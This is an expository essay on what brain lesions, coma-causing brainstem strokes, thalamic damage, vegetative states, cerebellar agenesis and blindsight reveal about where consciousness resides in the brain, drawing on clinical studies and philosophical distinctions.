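# What brain damage and separated hemispheres show about where consciousness resides

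## The question and the anatomy behind it

Consciousness is having experiences, such as seeing a colour, feeling a pain, dreaming or thinking. In humans it depends on the brain, and much of the evidence about how comes from people who have lost part of the brain to a stroke, a tumour, a wound or an operation. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in Scientific American's *The Footprints of Consciousness*, wrote that careful study of such patients is by far the richest source of knowledge about the relation between brain and mind. In a smaller group of patients, surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, and these patients' behaviour afterwards has led philosophers to ask whether one conscious person can become two. Both groups bear on the old question of where in the brain consciousness resides, but they do not give it an obvious answer.

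A small injury to the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, can cause coma, a state in which a person lies with closed eyes and cannot be roused. In *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, Parvizi and Damasio (2003) reviewed the scans of 47 people who had had a brainstem stroke. Nine of them had fallen into a coma, and in four of those nine the critical damage was only in the pons, a segment of the brainstem about two and a half centimetres long.

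In *Case Report*, Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022) examined a man in Copenhagen who had a stroke at 39 that destroyed nearly all of his right hemisphere, leaving a few patches on its inner and lower surfaces. Three years later he went back to part-time work as a graphic designer. At 45 he was alert, spoke fluently and scored 26 out of 30 on a standard test of general cognition. He did badly at recognising pictures from fragments (8 out of 20, where healthy people average 13), his left arm and leg were weak, and he had lost the left side of his field of view. He had lost far more brain volume than the four coma patients had. If consciousness were spread evenly through the brain, he should have lost more of it than any of them.

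Other people have also stayed conscious with one hemisphere, including some who lost the left, which handles language in most people and which the designer kept. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain*, studied six adults in whom surgeons had removed or disconnected one hemisphere in childhood to stop epilepsy. Two of them had lost the left hemisphere, and they scored 101 and 109 on an index of verbal comprehension whose population average is 100. Their operations came at ages six and eight, when the brain reorganises more readily than an adult's does. According to the 2024 review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, coma follows extensive damage to both hemispheres or small lesions (bounded areas of damaged or removed tissue) in certain places, and damage to one hemisphere does not typically cause it. The designer did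 slip towards coma in the first days, when his injured hemisphere swelled. Such swelling can shift the brain inside the skull and press on the brainstem, which is why surgeons removed part of his skull.

### What "where" can mean

Someone who asks where consciousness resides may want to know which parts of the brain it needs. Brain damage provides the most direct evidence on this. The strokes in the pons suggest that consciousness needs something there, and the designer's recovery shows that consciousness is possible without most of the right hemisphere.

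However, a part of the brain can be necessary for consciousness without being where consciousness resides. Consciousness also needs a beating heart, and nobody now concludes that it resides in the chest. So the question may be the narrower one of which neural activity an experience depends on most directly, leaving aside whatever only makes that activity possible.

Researchers can also look for the conscious subject, the single first-person point of view to which experiences belong. People ordinarily call a whole person conscious, whereas neuroscientists look for the explanation in parts of a person, and *The No-Report Paradigm* (2022) notes that researchers disagree on almost every aspect of how the two levels connect. Some brain-imaging work has linked the self to the cortical midline structures, areas on the inner faces of the hemispheres. *A Philosophical Perspective on the Relation between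 Cortical Midline Structures* objects that this work has mostly studied the ability to think about oneself. Being a subject is more basic, because it requires only a first-person perspective on the world, which a creature might have without ever representing it as its own. An area that is active when people think about themselves therefore need not be where the subject is located, if the subject has a location at all.

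Consciousness may not have a location. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein argued in 1934 that mind and body are two aspects of a unified organism, so no part of the brain could house the mind. Others in the 1950s identified mind with the integration of working parts, which leaves no centre to find. On the production view, brain activity generates or constitutes consciousness. Some theorists hold instead a transmission view, on which the brain only admits, filters or shapes consciousness, and a map of the tissue consciousness needs would show where the brain lets it in. The physiologist John Eccles, who took the mind to be immaterial, still thought it worth asking where mind and brain meet, and placed the link mainly in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

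Views about where consciousness resides have changed many times. Aristotle placed it in the heart and thought the brain cooled the blood, whereas a rival tradition, from Alcmaeon and Hippocrates, favoured the brain. By the fourth century AD the dispute was about which part of the brain was responsible. *Concepções materialistas sobre a sede imediata da consciência* (Pessoa Junior, 2020), a history of the problem, reports that Nemesius and Augustine chose the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, over its solid substance. Pessoa Junior says the physician Galen favoured the substance, but Koch says he favoured the ventricles. In 1649 Descartes proposed the pineal gland, which lies centrally, touches the fluid of the ventricles, and is single, whereas other parts come in pairs. He thought its singleness explained the unity of consciousness. In the early nineteenth century, Johannes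 Müller preferred the lowest part of the brainstem. From the 1870s most physiologists settled on the cortex, because extensive damage to it left people mentally impaired. Several neurophysiologists argued for deeper structures again in the 1950s, but the cortical view regained its dominance at the end of the 1960s. Pessoa Junior thinks the field dropped the deeper structures too quickly.

### Level, contents and report

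In the coma patients, the level of consciousness collapsed. Level means whether, and how fully, a person is conscious, from coma to full wakefulness. The designer kept his level but lost some of the contents of consciousness, which are the particular things a person experiences at a moment, such as a colour, a pain or a thought. He no longer sees what lies to his left. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, draw the distinction in much the same way, but warn that researchers disagree about whether levels form a single scale or vary along several dimensions, and about whether level and contents are fully separable.

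The philosopher Ned Block drew another distinction in 1995, between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, such as what it is like to see red or have a toothache. A state is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action, whether or not it is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) explains that a person may be conscious of something without ever mentioning it, as long as they could.

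This matters because researchers can observe only the use. They learn what someone experiences from reports, meaning any words or actions that show it, including pressing a button. Reports can fail in either direction. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, mention the sleepwalker, who walks and talks while perhaps experiencing nothing, and the dreamer, who lies still and silent during a vivid dream. A paralysed patient might have both experience and access but be unable to show it because they cannot move. It is harder to say whether there can be experience with no access at all, and it is unclear what evidence could show it. Block treated experience and access as two kinds of consciousness, but Mudrik and colleagues (2025) propose that consciousness requires both. On their proposal, a brain process with phenomenal character would not count as conscious if the person could never use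 it in any way.

### Enabling conditions and substrate

The substrate of consciousness is the neural activity on which experience most directly rests. An enabling condition is anything else consciousness needs. Tononi and Koch give the heartbeat and the supply of oxygenated blood as examples.

Separating them in practice is difficult. Since about 1990, neuroscientists have searched for the neural correlates of consciousness, usually defined as the smallest set of neural mechanisms that together suffice for a given experience while background conditions hold steady. The definition specifies the smallest set because the whole brain also suffices, and pointing to the whole brain explains nothing. A typical experiment compares brain activity when a person sees a faint picture with activity when the same person misses it. The difference will include more than the substrate. *Using brain stimulation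 to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* (de Graaf and Sack, 2014) sorts the findings of such experiments into prerequisites, which must occur for the experience to arise, consequences, which follow from it, and the substrate itself. A burst of attention just before the picture appears would be a prerequisite, and preparing to say "I saw it" would be a consequence.

De Graaf and Sack also word their definition so that people with opposed metaphysics can use it. They define the substrate as the brain events that directly caused the experience, reflected it, or were identical with it, depending on one's view. A materialist and a dualist could therefore agree on which activity is the substrate of seeing red and still disagree about what consciousness is.

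### The parts of the brain that matter here

The cerebral cortex is a folded, layered sheet of nerve cells that covers the brain's two hemispheres. Anatomists divide each hemisphere's cortex into four lobes. The occipital lobe, at the back, contains the first cortical stages of vision. The temporal lobe, at the side, includes areas for hearing and for recognising objects and faces. The parietal lobe, above the temporal lobe and behind the frontal lobe, receives touch along its front edge and processes spatial information. The frontal lobe contributes to movement, planning and speech. The corpus callosum, a large bundle of fibres, joins the two hemispheres.

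The thalamus, a paired structure deep in the middle of the brain, relays most sensory signals to the cortex and helps regulate wakefulness. The brainstem lies below it and consists, from top to bottom, of the midbrain, the pons and the medulla. It contains forty or more distinct clusters of nerve cells, many of which supply the cortex with chemicals that keep its cells aroused. The cortex does not stay awake by itself. According to *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, a 2022 review, a cortex that has lost its incoming connections and receives no stimulation produces slow electrical waves like those of sleep. This is how a stroke in the pons can leave the cortex unable to stay awake without damaging the cortex itself.

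The number of neurons in a brain region is a poor guide to whether consciousness depends on it. The cerebellum, tucked under the back of the hemispheres, holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, yet people who lose most of it become clumsy and slur their words without complaining of any loss of consciousness. Koch describes a 24-year-old woman who had grown up without a cerebellum. She had moderate trouble with movement and a mild mental impairment, but she talked clearly about her likes and dislikes and her life with her young daughter.

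Much of the wiring between body and hemispheres crosses over. The right hemisphere receives touch from the left side of the body and controls the left hand, and the left hemisphere does the same for the right side. Control of the fingers crosses almost completely, while each hemisphere retains some rough control of the upper arm on its own side. Both eyes send signals from the left of a person's point of gaze to the right hemisphere, so the designer lost the left half of what each eye sees and did not go blind in the left eye. In people with one hemisphere, the half of the brain that would normally register touch on one side is gone, so the remaining half must reorganise to take over the work, as Ralph Adolphs, one of Kliemann's co-authors, remarked in Caltech's *Patients missing one brain hemisphere show surprisingly intact neural connections*.

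Electroencephalography (EEG) and functional MRI measure physical signs of brain activity, not experience. EEG uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the small voltages that large populations of nerve cells produce together. Functional MRI tracks neural activity indirectly, by measuring the changes in blood flow and blood oxygen that accompany it.

### Reasoning from a lesion

In 1861 the French neurologist Paul Broca described a patient who could say only one word. The man's brain had widespread damage in the lower part of the left frontal lobe, and after a second such patient Broca concluded that producing speech depends on that region. Most arguments from brain damage similarly infer that a capacity needs a part of the brain because the capacity is lost when that part is destroyed. If the capacity survives, as with the cerebellum, the inference is that it did not need that part, at least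 in that person at the time of testing. Both inferences have known weaknesses, including that the brain can reorganise after injury.

Even a sound inference of this kind shows only that a part of the brain is necessary for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if destroying some neural activity abolishes an experience, the activity may have caused the experience or may have been the experience itself. The loss also doesn't show whether the injury damaged the substrate of consciousness or a condition that enables it. The brainstem is the most contested example. Koch compares it to a switch and says its chemicals prepare the cortex for experience but cannot produce experience on their own. Cleeremans and colleagues write that researchers still debate whether the brainstem's arousal systems only enable consciousness or also form part of its material basis. Both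 positions predict coma after a stroke in the pons, so such cases cannot settle the debate.

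## Damage that ends consciousness altogether

Most strokes in the brainstem do not cause coma. Of the 47 patients whose scans Parvizi and Damasio reviewed, 38 never fell into one. The main difference in the other nine was damage to the tegmentum, the part of the brainstem behind the main motor pathways. Among the 38 patients without coma, 29 had damage only outside the tegmentum, and nine had a very small injury on one side of it. Seven of the nine coma patients had damage on both sides of the tegmentum. The coma patients' lesions overlapped most in the upper pons, around several clusters of nerve cells that include the locus coeruleus and the parabrachial nucleus. Four of the coma patients also developed a very high body temperature without infection and died, so the tissue that sustains wakefulness seems to lie close to cells that regulate other vital functions.

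Damage shared by many coma patients may not be what caused the coma, because strokes follow the arteries, and a spot with a vulnerable blood supply will turn up in many lesions whatever the symptoms. Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, therefore compared 12 brainstem lesions that had caused coma with 24 that had not. They copied the outline of each lesion onto one standard brain, so that a given point meant the same place in every patient, and tested at each point whether the coma lesions covered it more often than the control lesions did. They found one small area where this was so, in the tegmentum of the upper pons, in or near the inner part of the parabrachial nucleus.

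Lesions reached this area in 10 of the 12 coma patients and 1 of the 24 controls, according to the hospital's announcement in Neuroscience News' *Insight Into the 'Seat of Human Consciousness'*. That gives a sensitivity of 83 per cent (the share of coma patients who have the damage) and a specificity of 96 per cent (the share of patients without coma who lack it). The chance that someone with damage there will fall into coma depends on both figures and on how common coma is in the group. In a group like Parvizi and Damasio's, where 9 in 47 were comatose, the chance would be a little over four in five.

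Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers calculated them from the same patients they used to find the area. With only twelve patients, the result also fits a true sensitivity anywhere from about 55 to 95 per cent. Two people went into coma with this area intact, and one person with damage to it did not. The area is the best single predictor of coma from a brainstem lesion, but it may not match exactly the tissue that matters.

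Animal experiments point to the same region. In the 1930s the physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the midbrain of cats, and their EEG changed to the slow waves of sleep. When he cut lower, between the brainstem and the spinal cord, the normal cycle of sleeping and waking continued. Later experimenters cut the pons at different levels and found that a difference of a few millimetres determined whether the EEG was normal or comatose.

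Nobody has yet identified the cells responsible for wakefulness. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* describes how researchers have silenced one chemical type of brainstem cell after another in mice and have seen, at most, a moderate loss of waking time. A toxin injected around the parabrachial nucleus did put rats into coma, but scientists studying taste and breathing had destroyed the same nucleus many times and reported no coma. Perhaps many groups of cells can each maintain wakefulness, so that only the loss of all of them causes coma. The review leans towards a small set of cells that nobody has tested yet, because wakefulness disappears so abruptly as the cut moves upwards.

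### How arousal reaches the cortex

The signals that keep the cortex awake start in the tegmentum of the upper pons and midbrain, and fibres carry them upwards by several routes. One route leads to the thalamus, especially its intralaminar nuclei. *The intralaminar thalamus* describes how these small groups of cells exchange signals with several frontal and posterior areas of the cortex. A second route leads to the hypothalamus and the basal forebrain, a group of cells beneath the front of the hemispheres that sends fibres to the cortex. Some brainstem cells, including those of the locus coeruleus, also send fibres directly to the cortex.

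An experiment on lightly anaesthetised rats suggests that the brainstem can activate the cortex without the thalamus, which most neurologists regarded for decades as the main relay between them. Stimulating the brainstem switched the rats' cortex into a waking rhythm. Numbing the basal forebrain with a local anaesthetic returned the cortex to sleep-like waves, but numbing the thalamus did not. The basal forebrain may not be necessary either, since animals with large lesions there have usually stayed awake, with a slower EEG.

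The human version of this network is hard to see because a scan of a living person cannot show such small structures in a reasonable time. Brian Edlow, Hannah Kinney and their colleagues instead studied the brains of three people who had died without neurological disease (Bertagnolli, *Researchers Map Neural Connections Key to Wakefulness in the Human Brain*, 2024). They stained the tissue to identify cell types and traced fibres with diffusion MRI, which infers the direction of fibres from the movement of water along them. The abstract in *Neural network that sustains wakefulness in humans* (MGH Center for Neurotechnology and Neurorecovery, 2024) lists pathways that join the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and basal forebrain to one another. Other pathways lead to the default mode network, a set of cortical areas that are most active when a person is awake but not busy with a task. In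 scans of 84 living volunteers, the best-connected meeting point between the two networks was the ventral tegmental area, a cluster of neurons in the midbrain that produces dopamine. The team has begun a trial to test whether stimulating this area can wake people from coma.

Three brains are a small sample, and PsyPost's *Mapping human consciousness* adds that the scans could not resolve individual fibres. A region can also be a hub without being necessary for wakefulness. When experimenters destroyed the ventral tegmental area and its neighbour, the substantia nigra, in cats and rats, the animals slept less, and the effect lasted. Briefly switching off only the dopamine cells, however, made mice less wakeful. The hub may therefore promote wakefulness in a brain that can stay awake without it.

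Some evidence from patients shows these pathways failing. *Multimodal MRI reveals three-tiered pathological co-alterations in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026) cites work by Samuel Snider and colleagues, who found about 20 per cent fewer connections from the tegmentum to the thalamus, hypothalamus and basal forebrain in comatose patients. Fischer and colleagues found that, in healthy people, activity in the area they linked to coma correlates with activity in two cortical regions, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex. In patients with disorders of consciousness, the connection between those two regions was weaker than normal.

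### Strokes in the thalamus

Aaron Boes and his colleagues examined 33 people with strokes in the thalamus, and the University of Iowa (2018) announced that even extensive injury there had not severely impaired consciousness. This counts against the thalamus being an essential relay, because destroying one should cause coma. Four of the 33 were in coma or stupor, a state from which only vigorous stimulation rouses a person, but in all four the damage extended into the brainstem.

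In *Can Pure Thalamic Strokes Lead to Severe Impairment of Arousal?*, Jaakkola, Likitalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with fifteen years of records from a Finnish hospital. They found nine patients in coma or stupor after a stroke that involved the thalamus. Five woke after doctors reopened the blocked artery, although part of their thalamus remained damaged. The four who did not wake all had damage that extended into the brainstem. Their damage overlapped in places that were intact in the other five patients and in 500 stroke patients without coma. Twenty-two of the 500 had strokes confined to the thalamus, and only one of those 22 was even drowsy.

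That comparison is weaker than the number 500 suggests. At least half of these patients scored 1 or less on a stroke severity scale that runs to 42, so the group probably included few people with large lesions on both sides of the thalamus. Three of the four patients who stayed in coma or stupor also had earlier strokes, which may have contributed.

*Neuroanatomical Basis of Coma in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, an August 2025 preprint by Zhang, White and colleagues, including Fischer and Boes, reached a different conclusion from a larger sample. The researchers analysed 476 stroke patients, 52 of them comatose, to test which combination of damage to the brainstem, thalamus, cerebellum and the rest of the brain best predicted coma. Damage to the brainstem and thalamus together predicted it best, and they call that combination both necessary and sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is hard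 to reconcile with Parvizi and Damasio's four patients who became comatose after damage to the pons alone. A statistical model can predict coma best with two predictors even if damage to one region is enough to cause it in some patients. The two contributions are also hard to separate in stroke patients, because arteries near the top of the brainstem feed both the midbrain and the thalamus, and one clot can injure both. Like the older studies, though, this one found that damage to the thalamus without damage to the brainstem did not produce coma.

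Damage to the thalamus can still reduce alertness. Fritsch, in *Frequency, clinical presentation and outcome of vigilance impairment*, found reduced alertness in 92 per cent of patients with strokes near the midline of the thalamus on both sides, compared with 21 per cent of those with a stroke on one side. The neurologist Nicholas Schiff holds that sudden injury to the central thalamus on both sides causes coma. Jaakkola and colleagues reply that in practically all such published cases the lesion probably reached the brainstem too. Their explanation seems the better one for lasting coma, though it rests on few cases.

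The route through the basal forebrain would explain why people with large thalamic lesions can stay awake. Animals with almost no thalamus can too. Surgeons removed nearly all of it from a group of cats, sparing only the parts that relay vision. The cats were awake and moving within one to three days, although a normal waking EEG took at least ten days to return. Rats with similarly extensive damage spent normal amounts of time asleep and awake.

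The thalamus may matter more for other aspects of consciousness than for wakefulness. Lutkenhoff (2015) measured shrinkage of deep brain structures in 143 patients with severe brain injuries and 96 healthy volunteers. Loss of purposeful behaviour was associated with shrinkage of the thalamus, whereas low arousal was associated with shrinkage elsewhere.

### Awake with no sign of awareness

Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and go through periods of sleep and waking, but show no sign of awareness. Doctors diagnose the state from behaviour, and it does not correspond to one fixed pattern of damage (*Different diseases, same circuits*, 2025). Brain scans have revealed awareness in some patients with this diagnosis, so the diagnosis establishes only that behavioural signs of awareness are missing.

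The best-known case is Karen Ann Quinlan, an American whose heart stopped in 1975 and who died ten years later without regaining consciousness. In *Neuropathological Findings in the Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan*, Kinney, Korein and colleagues (1994) reported that the worst damage was in the thalamus, on both sides, and not in the cortex, where most doctors would have expected it. Her cortex had scars mainly towards the back, and the arousal systems of her brainstem, hypothalamus and basal forebrain were intact. They took this as support for the view that the thalamus is critical for awareness. In letters published as *The Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan*, critics objected that the researchers had judged the loss of tissue only qualitatively. This is a serious objection because their claim depends on comparing the damage in two structures.

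Other patients enter the same state after different kinds of damage. *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* describes three patterns of damage, mainly in the cortex, the white matter (the fibres beneath the cortex) or the thalamus. When the brain goes without oxygen, cells can die in layers across much of the cortex. In a car crash, the head's sudden rotation can tear fibres throughout the brain, which isolates the cortex even where its cells survive. Doctors call this diffuse axonal injury, and *Differences in the Subcortical White Matter Integrity* (2026) identifies it as the most common cause of the vegetative state after a head injury. With the cortex dead or cut off, the patient can still wake up if the arousal system keeps working.

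*The Vegetative State and Stem Cells* reports that autopsies after either kind of injury commonly show widespread cell death in the thalamus, but not always in the cortex. Schiff attributes much of this thalamic cell loss to damage elsewhere, because the central thalamus connects to so much of the brain that injuries throughout the hemispheres affect it. The cell loss may therefore reflect how much of the cortex has been disconnected, and it is hard to tell from an autopsy years later whether it was also a direct cause of unconsciousness.

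*Neuropathology in vegetative and severely disabled patients after head injury* (2001) compares the brains of 35 people who died in a vegetative state with those of 30 who died severely disabled. The severely disabled group had more bruising of the cortex and less diffuse axonal injury. This is modest evidence that torn connections do more than local bruises to remove the signs of awareness. However, some vegetative patients also have brainstem damage. Jellinger (2025) argues from autopsies that brainstem lesions that develop after a head injury also affect how long patients remain unresponsive.

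Damage confined to the cortex can temporarily end consciousness, but no single part of it seems responsible. In *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem*, Snider, Hsu and colleagues (2020) studied 171 American veterans who had survived penetrating head wounds in Vietnam. Sixty-four had not lost consciousness, 91 had lost it for less than a day and 16 for longer. Larger wounds and wounds to the left hemisphere were more likely to cause loss of consciousness, but no single location predicted it.

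They then looked up each wound's location in brain scans of 1,000 healthy people to see how activity there related to activity in the coma area of the pons. The wounds that had caused unconsciousness tended to lie where activity fell as activity in the coma area rose. This inverse relationship surprised the researchers. They infer that these wounds disrupt a circuit linked to the brainstem. The force of a bullet or shell fragment may instead briefly stop the brainstem from working without leaving a lasting mark. The researchers traced the wounds on scans made 35 years later, which could not show such an effect.

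### Life without a cerebellum

*Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant who saw doctors about back pain. Scans showed that she had no cerebellum, the structure that holds most of the brain's nerve cells. Doctors had diagnosed cerebral palsy when she was two, because her movement and development were delayed, but nobody had ever scanned her brain. She had fallen often enough to break several bones. Her voice was flat, hoarse and slurred, her eyes made involuntary jerking movements, her limbs were poorly coordinated, and she walked with her feet wide apart. Her strength and sense of touch were normal.

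Their other patient, a retired mechanic of 70, had even more slurred speech and had left school after the fifth grade. The 24-year-old woman whom Koch describes developed more slowly as a child than her adult life suggests. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2014) report in *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* that she could not stand unaided until she was four, spoke intelligibly only at six and walked at seven.

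These adults may be unusually fortunate. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* (2022) reports that few data exist on living patients and that outcomes range from early death to varying degrees of difficulty with movement. Their brains also developed without a cerebellum, so other regions may have taken over some of its work. Even so, the accountant was plainly conscious without one. The accountant's pons was also underdeveloped, because the fibres that normally join it to the cerebellum were missing. So in the brainstem too, which cells and connections survive matters more than how much tissue survives.

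### Switch or part of the substrate

Recent papers defend both Koch's comparison of the brainstem to a switch and the rival view that brainstem activity is part of the substrate of consciousness. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* (2025) treats arousal as necessary but not sufficient for awareness. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) argues instead that consciousness has a subcortical origin, partly because severe but selective damage to the cortex leaves wakefulness and emotional reactions in place.

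The lesion series is consistent with both readings, because each coma patient's stroke stopped the tegmentum from arousing the cortex and also removed whatever the tegmentum might contribute to experience directly. More patients or sharper maps would outline the critical area better but would not separate these effects. To separate them, researchers would need cases in which the brainstem works without the cortex, or the cortex works without the brainstem.

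Vegetative patients come close to having a working brainstem without a working cortex, and their lack of visible awareness fits the view that the brainstem only switches consciousness on. Those who think the brainstem is part of what produces consciousness can answer that it may not be enough on its own, or that these patients may have feelings they cannot show. Some theorists hold that the brainstem can produce consciousness without a cortex, based mainly on evidence from children born with very little cortex.

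Bremer's operation comes closer to a cortex without a brainstem. Some animals with a severed midbrain gradually regained a waking EEG over the following month, and people who survive a coma-causing stroke in the pons or midbrain follow a similar course. If those animals' forebrains had become conscious again, the lower brainstem could hardly be an irreplaceable part of the substrate of consciousness. But the cut had also disconnected the forebrain from almost all the muscles an animal could use to show any experience. The EEG cannot show whether the animals were conscious either, because it does not always match wakefulness. People who take a moderate dose of the drug atropine, for example, have slow brain waves but can still hold a conversation.

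## Damage that removes one part of experience

Damage to one area of the cortex usually leaves a person awake and conscious but changes what they can experience. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back*, list many such losses after damage towards the back of the brain. A lesion just behind the boundary between the frontal and parietal lobes can remove sensations of touch. A lesion on the underside of the right temporal lobe can leave someone unable to recognise faces, and one in the left temporal lobe can make spoken words unintelligible. These losses differ in kind, since someone who cannot recognise a face still sees it, whereas someone who has lost colour vision seems to lack the experience of colour altogether.

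### Colour, motion and one side of space

Colour experience depends on cortex in the lower part of the occipital lobe. Charles Heywood and colleagues studied MS, a man who had lost tissue on the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes in both hemispheres to encephalitis. MS could not name colours or arrange coloured discs by hue. He could still find a shape that differed from its background only in colour, so his brain was using differences in wavelength to detect edges even though he could not see the colours themselves.

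*A Legion of Lesions* (Kozuch, 2023) reports the psychologist Robert Kentridge's observation that some patients who lose colour vision never speak of a grey world, and respond as though colour words had stopped making sense. Boly and colleagues note that in severe cases patients may be unaware that anything is missing.

In 1983 Josef Zihl and his colleagues described a woman, LM, who had lost the experience of motion after damage to the back of both hemispheres. When she poured tea it looked frozen, and she could not see the level rising in the cup. People in a room were suddenly in one place and then another, but she had not seen them move. She could still see colours and recognise objects. The loss can also affect only half of the visual field. *Impaired visual motion perception in the contralateral hemifield* attributes this to damage on the outer surface of the opposite occipital lobe,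 probably including the human counterpart of an area that processes motion in monkeys.

Neglect is a failure to notice things on one side, usually the left, and most often follows damage to the lower parietal cortex of the opposite hemisphere. *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness* (Kozuch, 2013) describes how a patient may eat the food on only half of the plate or shave only half of his face. John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed a patient, PS, two drawings of a house that were identical except for flames coming from the left side of one. She said the houses were the same. When they asked which she would rather live in, she usually chose the one that was not burning. Later tests on other patients gave mixed results.

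PS may have registered the flames without experiencing them, or she may have experienced them too faintly to describe. Neglect may not remove experience at all. Kozuch thinks it is a disorder of attention, because patients with damage to the relevant area in both hemispheres do not neglect both sides, as they should if each area were necessary for experience of the opposite side. The philosopher Ned Block has cited two studies of neglect patients as evidence that people can see unconsciously, but Phillips (2016) disputes this reading in *Consciousness and Criterion*. Researchers have studied the same question far more thoroughly in people with blindsight.

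### Blindsight

The primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the occipital lobe, is the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. A person who loses it in one hemisphere typically reports seeing nothing on the opposite side. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) reviews the two best-known cases. GY lost nearly all of his left V1 after a traffic accident at age eight. He says he lost all vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. DB, the first such patient of the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz, had a lesion in his right V1 and reported seeing nothing on his left.

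Both men could nonetheless answer questions about what was there. In a forced-choice test, the experimenter shows something on the blind side and the patient must pick from a set of answers, even if it feels like a guess. With two possible answers, guessing gives about 50 per cent correct over many trials. DB could distinguish lines of different orientation, and an X from an O. GY could distinguish directions of movement, almost perfectly in some conditions, and emotional expressions on faces. In another version of the test, a stimulus appears in one of two short periods and the patient must choose which.

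A second visual pathway, from the eyes to the midbrain, may explain some of this ability. It evolved earlier and survives the loss of V1. Weiskrantz had removed V1 from a rhesus monkey, Helen, who seemed completely blind a year later. His student Nicholas Humphrey, who tells the story in *Phenomenal consciousness*, sat with her and offered treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light. After seven years she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts.

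The patients' abilities are narrower than their successes suggest. DB could not distinguish a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, which suggests that he had told an X from an O by the orientation of their lines rather than their shapes. GY could tell almost perfectly whether a patch was red or green, but not if it appeared while his eyes were closed and he then opened them. He seems to have relied on the sudden change when the patch appeared. DB's case is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because metal clips in his brain have prevented researchers from mapping the lesion, and he later seemed to regain some ordinary sight.

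### Unconscious vision or degraded vision

Most researchers think blindsight patients can use visual information without any experience of it. Phillips thinks they have very poor conscious vision, quite unlike ordinary sight, and are reluctant to say that they see. He argues this using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how willing they are to report it.

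The visual system's response varies randomly in strength from trial to trial, but is stronger on average when a stimulus is present. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average response with a stimulus and the average without one, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how strong a response must be before the person says "yes", measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A cautious person has a high criterion and often says "no" when a stimulus is present. A person choosing which of two periods contained the stimulus doesn't need this threshold, because they can pick the period that produced the stronger response.

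Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's criterion was about 2 when he had to say whether a stimulus was there, and about 0 when he had to choose which of two periods contained it. For someone with a sensitivity of 1.5 and a criterion of 2, signal detection theory predicts that he will say "yes" to only about one stimulus in ten, yet choose the right period about 86 per cent of the time. A single visual signal, which might be conscious, can therefore produce a large gap between what a person reports and what he can do.

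The theory also predicts that sensitivity measured by choosing between periods should be √2 times the sensitivity measured by yes-or-no answers. This held for moving stimuli on GY's blind side, but for stationary ones he did better at choosing than his yes-or-no answers predicted. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) reports a similar gap in two macaques with damage to V1 on one side. One explanation, which Azzopardi and Cowey themselves proposed and Phillips adopts, is that GY's criterion varied from trial to trial, which would make his yes-or-no answers less consistent and so make his sensitivity look lower than it was.

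In their reply, *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau ask why the criterion should waver for stationary stimuli and not for moving ones. They suggest that GY could not keep it steady because he had no conscious experience of the stationary stimuli. They also emphasise an experiment that used weaker stimuli on GY's good side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side.

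Phillips answers that equal accuracy does not mean equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell from a traffic light's position that it means stop, while someone who cannot recognise shapes can tell from its colour. GY might likewise have relied on an unfamiliar experience on his blind side that he hesitated to call seeing. But Michel and Lau point out that he was just as willing to bet money on his answers on that side as on the other, which makes general caution an unlikely explanation. His bets also followed his accuracy less closely on the blind side, as if he knew that he tended to be right but could not tell on which trials.

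Changing the question can change what patients report. When experimenters asked GY to press a button if he saw something, he almost never responded to lights on his blind side. When they asked him to press it if he was aware of something, he responded across much of that side. GY has compared moving stimuli to a black shadow on a black background and to a mouse under a blanket. In one experiment, he said he was "seeing a lot".

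More detailed scales of awareness have given similar results. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) tested a woman, GR, who showed typical blindsight when she could answer only yes or no. On a four-point scale, her above-chance performance coincided with vague experiences. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) tested another woman, SL, with both kinds of scale, and Phillips takes her results to support his view too. However, Michel and Lau note that SL performed at chance in four of five tasks while reporting awareness on more than half of the trials. Her awareness cannot have given her much information about the features she was trying to distinguish.

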